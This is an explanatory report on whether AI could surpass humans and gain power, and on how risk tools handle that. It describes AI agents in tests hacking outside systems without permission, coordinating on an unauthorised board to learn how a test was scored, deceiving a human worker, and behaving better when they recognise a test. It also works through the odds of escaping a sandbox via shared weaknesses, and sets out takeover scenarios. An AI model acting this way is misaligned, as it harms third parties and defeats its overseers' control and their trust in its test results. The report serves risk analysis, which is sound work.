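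*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a less well-defined task, which was to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, the judges may have favoured their own approach, and stronger models have since appeared. Even so, the result suggests that deciding what would make a convincing answer was harder for these systems than writing the code.

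### Limits on any intelligence

Some tasks have a ceiling, and people have already reached it in a few. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful ten-year-old, because perfect play always ends in a draw. For most of the work people care about, the ceiling is above the human level.

Chaotic systems limit prediction by people and machines equally. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. In practice the gain would be smaller, since errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster. But today's forecasts still fall short of the theoretical limit, so a better forecaster could improve on them somewhat.

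Some computational problems are hard for anyone. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items. However, this limit applies to the worst cases, and to methods that find the exact answer. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is one such problem, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. Good methods exploit the structure of real examples, and a more capable system might find more of that structure. Similarly, the attempted proofs that machines cannot learn human behaviour from examples leave out the structure of that behaviour.

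Experiments take time, however clever the person or program that designs them. A cancer trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years to produce results. A machine could choose better drugs to test, run more trials at once or find an early sign in the blood that a treatment is working. These improvements could be very valuable, but tumours would still grow at the same rate. Medicine and economics may therefore advance much more slowly than mathematics, even with superhuman AI.

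Diminishing returns affect people and machines differently. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, a hundred times as much training compute cuts the part of a model's error that training can remove by about half. That much compute is expensive, but a company can buy it, whereas people cannot enlarge their brains. Research becomes harder for both as they use up the easy ideas. This could slow progress near the human level, but it would stop progress exactly there only by coincidence.

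### Machines that improve machines

AI could also speed up its own progress by doing AI research. Whether the result would be an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A simple model works as follows:

1. Let r be the number of times capability doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.
2. To double capability once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). With r = 0.5, it must grow fourfold.
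3. Suppose AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as capable does it twice as fast.
4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | If the first takes 12 months, the next three take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7, 9.5 and 8.5 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12 and 12 months |
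| 0.5 | 2 | 24, 48 and 96 months |

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but we can't tell from the model whether this would happen just above the human level or far beyond it.

Nobody knows r at all precisely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress would accelerate rapidly at the high end of that range and slow down at the low end.

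The philosopher David Thorstad argues against an explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), saying that sustained acceleration is an extraordinary claim that needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered. One of his objections is that ideas get harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Even so, r was about 5 by this measure, well above 1. Research on chips grew by about 7 percent a year, so the total amount done doubled roughly every ten years, while density doubled every two.

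Thorstad could reply that chip density is not intelligence. He points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in areas such as chess and weather forecasting. How serious this objection is depends on how the gains are measured. Each additional 400 rating points in chess multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. General intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear what doubling it would mean.

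Bottlenecks are a more serious objection. If thinking and programming take 90 percent of a research project and waiting for experiments takes 10 percent, making the first part instant speeds up the whole project only tenfold. AI research needs experiments on expensive chips, and a smarter researcher can't quickly produce more chips. If doubling capability made research only 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast, each doubling would take about 26 percent longer than the last, even with r = 1.2. The assumption in step 3 therefore matters as much as r.

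Thorstad also mentions physical limits on chips and energy, which must eventually stop any acceleration. None of his objections implies a ceiling at the human level. Even with r = 0.5, capability keeps growing, and AI could surpass humans slowly enough for people to anticipate it.

More than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, took rapid acceleration seriously in a joint paper in September 2026. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that, by some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could carry out research projects that last months by mid-2028. If METR's 16-hour figure from March 2026 doubled every four months, it would pass 1,700 hours by mid-2028, or about ten months of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, its average pace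 between 2019 and 2025, it would reach about 230 hours, or six weeks. The forecast therefore depends on the faster trend continuing, and on success at well-specified tasks carrying over to open-ended research.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of general AI differ partly because forecasters define it differently. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has separate questions for a weaker and a stronger version. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records). Jack Clark gave estimates in May 2026, as The Decoder reported.

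| Forecaster | What would have to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | one system that passes a text conversation test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | one system that also handles images and sound, answers expert questions, programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
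| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its own successor with no human involvement | about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |

The dates for experts and superforecasters assume that such AI arrives this century. The experts gave this an 80 percent chance, so their answers imply a chance of only about 40 percent by 2050. Their definition is so demanding that it would exclude a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and scientists but was a mediocre primary school teacher. A system could meet Metaculus's weaker definition and still be unable to do most jobs. Clark's definition concerns one kind of work, which his own company is trying to automate.

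All these forecasts came before the autumn's mathematical results. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested in October that people and AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Superforecasters gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, tests and theorems have answers that a computer can check, and AI has improved fastest on such problems. Experts could be far too cautious about mathematics and still be right that AI able to do every office job will arrive more slowly.

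## What superhuman AI would mean for people

If AI comes to outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, what happens to people will depend largely on how much power greater intelligence brings. People could lose control of their future to machines if intelligence is what lets one group control another. But if power comes mainly from money, factories, armies and laws, machines could be far more intelligent than people and still work for them.

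### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell thinks intelligence brings a great deal of power, and he calls the worry that more intelligent machines could gain power over people the gorilla problem. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas were also the ancestors of humans. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet Russell writes, in a passage quoted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), that they have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Few people ever wished gorillas harm, but people wanted farmland, timber and minerals from the places where gorillas lived. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the same point about tigers, and quotes Geoffrey Hinton's remark that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

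Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds the analogy suggestive but incomplete. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. A person without education or tools might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many places, as the marooned explorers did. Gorillas lost their forests to societies that had centuries of accumulated technology as well as intelligence. This difference offers limited reassurance, because AI models learn from much of what those societies have written down.

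Carlsmith's main objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. AI developers choose what a model learns from, test it and decide where to use it. How much this helps depends on how well they can control the result.

### Small forces and large empires

Some human conquests look like a closer comparison. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz and gave Portugal a strong hold on Indian Ocean trade. People who worry about an AI takeover conclude that a small force with modestly better technology and planning can defeat a much larger one.

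But the conquerors had other advantages. By the time Cortés besieged the capital, well over 90% of his army were local allies with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. Pizarro arrived just as the Incas were ending a civil war. Albuquerque is the best case for the argument, because disease gave him no advantage in Asia and many of his opponents had guns. But he had ships with heavy cannon, he held ports rather than whole countries, and he failed to take Aden.

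Both sides in these wars had the same kind of brain, so the conquests can't show what greater intelligence does. They do show that a small group can win by using other people's strength, so an AI system might not need its own army. Japan's history suggests that having time to respond also matters. When better-armed foreign fleets arrived in the 1850s, Japan learned from them, modernised its army and industry, and stayed independent.

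### Why a clever system may not be a powerful one

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that "intelligence" conflates capability, meaning what a system can do, with power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. They regard power as the one that matters for risk. People already gain huge capabilities from tools without handing over control, and a company can give an AI system a difficult task without giving it access to the company's bank account. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that control will stay "primarily in the hands of people and organizations", and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

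They also expect change to be slow. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains that they distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. Building a new language model is an invention, using it to make a better legal research tool is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt that tool is diffusion. Each step takes time, and a better model mainly shortens the first. Narayanan notes that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

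Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, makes a related argument from the Manhattan Project. Los Alamos, where physicists including Niels Bohr and Richard Feynman worked on the atomic bomb, accounted for 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington State that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Mukunda's column in News India Times takes these figures from the historian Alex Wellerstein and quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, telling Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

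Work that makes up a small share of a project's cost can still be essential. Without Los Alamos, the plants would have produced metal that nobody knew how to turn into a bomb. The plants also depended on physics done elsewhere, so the 4 percent leaves out much of the project's thinking. Better ideas can also replace equipment. Modern centrifuges enrich uranium with roughly a fiftieth of the electricity required by gaseous diffusion, one of the wartime methods. But engineers took decades to perfect centrifuges, and using them still requires building a plant.

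The Manhattan Project is better evidence that clever people may have little control over what they create. In June 1945 some of its scientists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without first demonstrating it. The government used it two months later. It could ignore the scientists because it owned the plants, the bombs and the aircraft.

Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most valuable where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics, programming and weather forecasting. In 1903 Samuel Langley had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights flew after testing as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Cancer researchers get feedback much more slowly. But the Wrights' success partly counts against Mukunda's conclusion, because they had fewer resources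 than Langley and succeeded by finding a cheap way to test ideas, which is itself a use of intelligence.

Capability is also harder to separate from power when people follow a system's advice. According to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. The executives would keep the formal power, but overruling a system that is nearly always right would be expensive when competitors follow theirs.

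### How a system could gain power

A capable system could use its intelligence to get things it lacks, for example by hiring people. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes an early test in which GPT-4 needed to pass a check designed to keep out computer programs. It pretended to have impaired vision and persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to help. A researcher carried out GPT-4's instructions on the website, so the test is better evidence that it could deceive people than that it could act on its own.

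The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected no such leap because, according to the summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, persuasion and political forecasting contain so much "irreducible error" that nobody can be dramatically better at them than people are. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which a charitable donation tests only mildly, but the result still makes the prediction less convincing.

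The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what many copies can do together. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored. OpenAI discovered only a week after the attack ended that its agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

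AI drives Waymo's cars, but people build, charge and repair them. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI can gain money, helpers and access to computers. Nothing yet shows that it could keep power stations and chip factories running without people, and a system that cannot do this still depends on people.

### Science and health

Dario Amodei gives the optimistic case in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). According to Mukunda's column, Amodei predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and that cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 percent or more. He argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing, produce much of the progress in biology, and that a much larger number of capable researchers could make such discoveries about ten times as often.

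Amodei accepts that intelligence cannot easily speed up slow experiments or predict chaotic systems. He adds that laws and public reluctance can delay a treatment that works, and that some data do not exist yet. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. A cleverer designer could have saved two days at most. The other eleven months were still much shorter than the usual wait, partly because governments paid for factories before the trials had finished and partly because so many people were catching the disease that the trials produced results quickly.

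More effective drugs could also make trials smaller. Suppose 20 percent of patients recover without treatment. To show reliably that a drug raises the recovery rate to 25 percent, researchers need about 1,100 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 80 percent, about ten in each group are enough. Researchers would still need many patients and several years to find rare or delayed side effects.

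Amodei's tenfold acceleration therefore requires that most of the delay in medicine come from not knowing what to try, or from trials that better treatments would shorten. It also requires AI that does what researchers ask. Mukunda doubts the first condition and expects testing to remain the limit.

### Work and wages

An economy that grew quickly through AI might have less need for workers. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. The argument runs as follows:

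1. Computers can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, at some finite cost in computation.
2. The supply of computation keeps growing without limit.
3. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless there is more of it or its price soars. Producing energy is a likely example. Other work, such as live performance, is supplementary, because growth can continue without more of it.
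4. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work. It may leave some supplementary work to people, because the computation is more valuable elsewhere.
5. No worker can then earn more than the cost of the computation that would do the same job.

In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computation available, H is the amount needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computation. Workers together earn A × H. Suppose 100 workers could each be replaced by 50,000 units a year, and each unit produces one dollar of output (the numbers are invented):

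| Computation (units) | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
| 50 million | $55 million | $5 million | 9% |
| 500 million | $505 million | $5 million | 1% |

Each worker still earns $50,000, but nearly all the new income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Any group of them could set up a zone without AI and work as they used to, so in a competitive economy, employers outside the zone must pay them at least what they could earn inside it. Individual workers can still lose income. If computing power is scarce, companies automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. But if computing power is plentiful and automation only requires a better algorithm, a skill can lose much of its value as soon as someone finds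 that algorithm.

In his paper, Restrepo writes that much of today's work "may never be automated", but even people who kept such jobs could not expect their wages to keep rising. Fortune (2026) overstates his claim, presenting him as arguing that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, find the benefit to workers "much less assured". The zone without AI would have to compete with a much richer economy for the land, energy and raw materials it needs. Restrepo acknowledges this, but expects AI to increase the supply of these resources. Thompson and his colleagues also point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a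 job. Thompson and his colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

They also doubt that computation will become abundant soon. Chip performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Another of their examples, a best AI score of 16 percent on ARC-AGI-2, is already out of date, as even some lighter models now score far higher.

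If Restrepo's two assumptions hold, cheap machines will reduce workers' share of income even if they do everything people tell them to. Whether people become poorer depends mostly on who owns the machines and how governments tax them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Governments would have to want to share that income. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and because workers spend their wages, companies make things that people want. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of the economy's output and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep many people fairly content. People could lose this influence in four steps:

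1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at nearly every job, including management.
2. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that do not.
3. Governments come to live on taxes from AI profits instead of people's work, and have less reason to listen to voters.
4. AI companies use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, so the earlier steps become hard to reverse.

In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have little say over the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until people cannot afford basic needs. No AI system has to seek power or coordinate with others for this to happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies the risk as unintentional.

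Oil states offer a partial test. Governments funded mainly by oil are often less accountable to their citizens, which supports the third step. Norway is an exception, as it was a stable democracy before it found oil and saves much of the income for the public. Good institutions can therefore survive a source of wealth that needs few workers. But Norway, like every other country so far, still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

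In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios leave out conflict. Every feedback loop in them makes the problem worse, and nobody successfully resists. He expects people to act on what they think is coming, much as customers who fear a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of superhuman AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity.

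Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would make it harder for people to coordinate resistance, but they have not shown that resistance would fail. Its success depends largely on timing, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. For gradual disempowerment to happen, AI would have to replace people in politics and security as well as in business, and people would have to wait to resist until they had lost most of their leverage.

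### Sudden loss of control

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect a much faster end. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In outline, their reasoning is:

1. Developers do not write a model's goals, and nobody can reliably read them from its parameters.
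2. Training on long, difficult tasks favours systems that pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones developers intended. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception.
4. Energy, materials and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so the system will seek them.
5. A superintelligence could hide its intentions until it was sure to win, and could use methods that nobody had anticipated.
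6. People would die because the system used up what they need to live, or because they might build a rival.

A superhuman AI could harm people without hating them. Brookings retells Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It takes resources from everything else, then fights the people who try to stop it, because stopping would mean fewer paper clips.

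Carlsmith divides a similar argument into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but look useful | 40% |
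| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Raising both 40 percent estimates to 80 percent would give about 21 percent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about those two claims, which concern how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could stop a dangerous one in time.

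Some critics reject the idea that AI has goals of its own. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making", and compares them to libraries, markets and bureaucracies. The science writer Michael Shermer says most predictions of doom wrongly treat computers as if they had human emotions. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that it hardly matters whether we call a harmful action aggressive. Brookings also describes AI as a tool without purposes, but accepts that a badly specified task could be disastrous. In 2025, Brookings considered the danger remote because AI agents could not do research even as well as an ordinary technician. Agents have since done all the engineering for two research projects.

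The agents' attack on Hugging Face is modest evidence for steps 3 and 4, since they broke into another company's systems to pursue something their developers had not intended. It is not evidence for step 5, because the agents did not keep the attack secret for long and were apparently only trying to understand a test.

To survive human extinction, an AI system would also have to be able to run the physical economy, or it would soon lose its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to gain this ability before killing everyone. For extinction to happen suddenly, one system or a group of cooperating copies would have to get far ahead before people, or other AI systems working for them, could respond.

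### Signs that intelligence is the bottleneck

Prices would give an early indication of what limits progress. In Restrepo's model, a bottleneck becomes very expensive if its supply stays fixed while the economy grows. Suppose AI makes expert thinking cheap. If laboratory time, electricity and places in clinical trials then become much more expensive while the number of useful products hardly changes, something other than intelligence is holding back progress. If output instead rises quickly with the same laboratories and power stations, a shortage of intelligence was the main limit.

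Approved treatments are a better measure of AI's effect on medicine than promising molecules. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI raised that to one in two, better thinking would have prevented many failed trials, even if each trial took just as long. If companies tested ten times as many molecules and the approval rate stayed the same, trials would be the bottleneck.

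Researchers could measure how far intelligence brings power by giving AI systems of different abilities the same small budget and legal limits, and letting them run real businesses for several years. Mukunda would expect the stronger systems to pull ahead in trading and software, where feedback is quick, but much less in construction or farming. If they also won in construction and farming, by hiring better people, negotiating lower prices and making fewer mistakes, greater intelligence would be a much more general source of power than he thinks.

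## What existing risk tools assume, and where a smarter system breaks them

Risk managers deal with dangers they cannot predict exactly, from reactor accidents to bank robbery. Their tools rely on assumptions about the source of the danger, some of which fail if the source can plan. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that AI agents under test had got into outside systems without permission, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). None of these agents was superhuman in general, so the incidents are better evidence about present practice than about superintelligence.

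### Likelihood times consequence

ISO 31000 is the international standard for risk management. It defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives". To assess a risk, a manager identifies something that could happen, estimates how likely it is and how bad the results would be, and decides whether that is acceptable. The standard gives no formula, but many users write

risk = likelihood × consequence

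A warehouse with a 1 percent annual chance of a $2 million fire has an expected loss of $20,000 a year. Sprinklers that halve that chance are worth buying if they cost less than $10,000 a year.

Critics argue that this method cannot handle superintelligence. Their case runs as follows:

1. A manager must first identify the event. Nobody has data on what a superintelligence would do, so people imagine a human opponent instead.
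2. Without an identified event, nobody can estimate its likelihood or consequence. Even asteroid strikes have left a record.
3. Managers tend to follow one risk at a time and miss failures that spread.
4. A superintelligence would study the safeguards and work around them, as professional criminals and terrorists do.
5. Developers should therefore watch the system for signs that it is turning against them, while it is still too weak to succeed.

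The first two steps are right about the missing data, but every new technology starts without an accident record. The gap matters more here because the possible harm is so large. If a superintelligence could kill all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be 8,000 at a likelihood of one in a million and 80 million at one in a hundred, so the result depends almost entirely on which likelihood we guess.

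The third step is weaker. IEC 31010, a companion standard to ISO 31000, describes dozens of techniques, including game theory (the study of opponents who respond to each other) and some for failures that spread. The fourth step is sound, but it also applies to human criminals.

The critics also describe an attack that an ordinary risk plan could handle, in which an AI gains access to a network, spreads to others and takes control of resources. They expect a superintelligence to do something subtler. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents carried out something close to the simpler attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud. A manager who had planned for a human intruder could have identified this risk, though a much more capable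 system might be harder to anticipate.

The critics suggest watching for signs such as unusual power use, but this has the same gap as the method they reject, because someone still has to know which signs come before a betrayal. A manager who lacks that knowledge can still limit the consequences, just as a shop that banks its cash every night limits its loss however a thief gets in.

### Two safeguards that fail together

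Probabilistic risk assessment can cover accidents that have never happened, because engineers know how often individual valves, pumps and switches fail. They often set out the calculation as a fault tree. The accident goes at the top, with the failures that could cause it below. AND means that all of them must occur, and OR means that any one is enough. Here is a small tree for an agent in a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, with a filter on its network connection:

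- The agent reaches the internet (AND)
  - The sandbox fails: 1 use in 100
  - The network filter fails: 1 use in 100

If the failures are independent, both occur in 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000 uses. An agent that makes 10,000 attempts gets out at least once with a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

It does better if it finds a weakness that both safeguards share, such as one password that controls both. If only 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, the chance that both fail in one use is

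0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. On the other hand, each attempt may set off an alarm. The last column of this table assumes an alarm that notices only one attempt in 1,000, and staff who then stop the agent:

| | One attempt | 10,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts, with the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.01% | 63% | 9% |
| 5 percent of failures shared | 0.06% | 99.7% | 37% |

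Even a poor alarm helps a great deal if someone acts on it. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, but the staff on call decided the test could continue.

The table treats each attempt as independent of the others, which suits pumps that wear out better than software. If a filter has no flaw, repeated attempts will all fail, but an agent that finds a flaw may get through every time. Such an agent can also target the shared weakness deliberately, whereas accidental failures involve it 5 percent of the time. Rates that engineers collected from accidental failures therefore do not apply to deliberate ones.

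Shared weaknesses also occur where nobody is attacking. In 2011 a single tsunami knocked out nearly all the emergency generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant. Engineers allow for such common causes, but only the ones they know about. At OpenAI, the agents that broke into internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the same break-in put a second safeguard at risk. Companies can share a weakness too. An outside firm, Irregular, was running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models hacked other companies. It said Meta's case involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

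### Fault trees for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for superintelligence itself. The accident at the top is an AI that improves itself until it can dominate the world, and then causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Someone builds an AI that can start the process.
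3. Containment fails.
4. People try to make its goals safe and fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Preventing any one of these conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe, so the tree shows where people could act. Review boards could help prevent the second condition by turning down risky projects. Restrictions built into the AI, or other AI systems that police it, could help prevent the third, and research on safe goals could help prevent the fourth.

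Barrett and Baum deliberately gave no probabilities, because many are highly uncertain. Their *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017) adds that the risk depends on whether people develop safety measures before anyone builds a superintelligence, so an analyst has to estimate when each will arrive.

Shared causes would be a problem here too. If each condition had an even chance and all six were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 64. But an AI capable enough to defeat containment might also be good at hiding unsafe goals and hard to deter. If the third, fourth and sixth conditions always occurred together, the chance would be 1 in 16. Carlsmith's six-step estimate avoids the error of assuming independence, because each probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true.

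A fault tree also leaves out any route to failure that the people who built it did not think of. Barrett and Baum acknowledge this by including a branch for "other" kinds of self-improving AI, but the probability of that branch is hard to estimate. Reactor engineers can miss a route too, but a smarter system might search for the routes its engineers missed, which a reactor cannot do.

### Three million clean trials

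Developers can also run a system many times and count how often it fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that

failure rate < 3 / n

If a system passes every trial, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1 in 100. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes 3 million clean trials. If each trial lasts an hour, a thousand machines would need 125 days. Testers would have to start again for a substantially changed model.

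The rule works only if the tests resemble real use. When Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, it found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations, or about one per 47,000 runs. But in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. That rate, 8 percent, is nearly 4,000 times Anthropic's. The institute had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to test the limits of what the agents could do, while many of Anthropic's runs may have given the models no way to act outside the test. Neither figure measures how often products on sale fail.

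Some models can recognise that they are in a test, and they may behave better when they do. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 300,000 of 3 million clean trials count as evidence, which raises the limit to 1 in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials are no evidence of how it will behave in use. Regulators met this problem in a much simpler machine when Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

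A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test, which may have happened in Anthropic's three incidents. The instructions described an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with the testing partner had left the machines connected to the internet, as TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recounts. Such confusion cannot fully explain what happened in the British tests, though, because Anthropic found its model Mythos 5 very hard to turn away from an attack even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

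### Learning from accidents

Flying became much safer partly because investigators studied crashes and regulators made airlines fix the causes. This works when people survive to apply the lesson and the same causes are likely to recur. In a 2002 paper, Nick Bostrom pointed out that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, which threaten to end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, because there would be no second attempt. His point applies equally to an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, so it does not depend on how intelligent an AI is.

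Small accidents can still teach people about large ones if they have causes in common. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, defines such events. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that break the limits of its task or of human oversight, although neither its operator nor an attacker told it to. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in an ordinary cyberattack an information system is the target. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order requires the agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the term includes present-day systems.

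The practices are voluntary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that they also call for a structured risk assessment before training runs and evaluations. The agencies are therefore keeping ordinary risk management and adding to it.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. About a month before the alert in June, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Barrett and Baum cite research that may help explain why organisations fail to act on such warnings. People tend to become less worried after a near-miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, and more worried if they see it as one that almost did.

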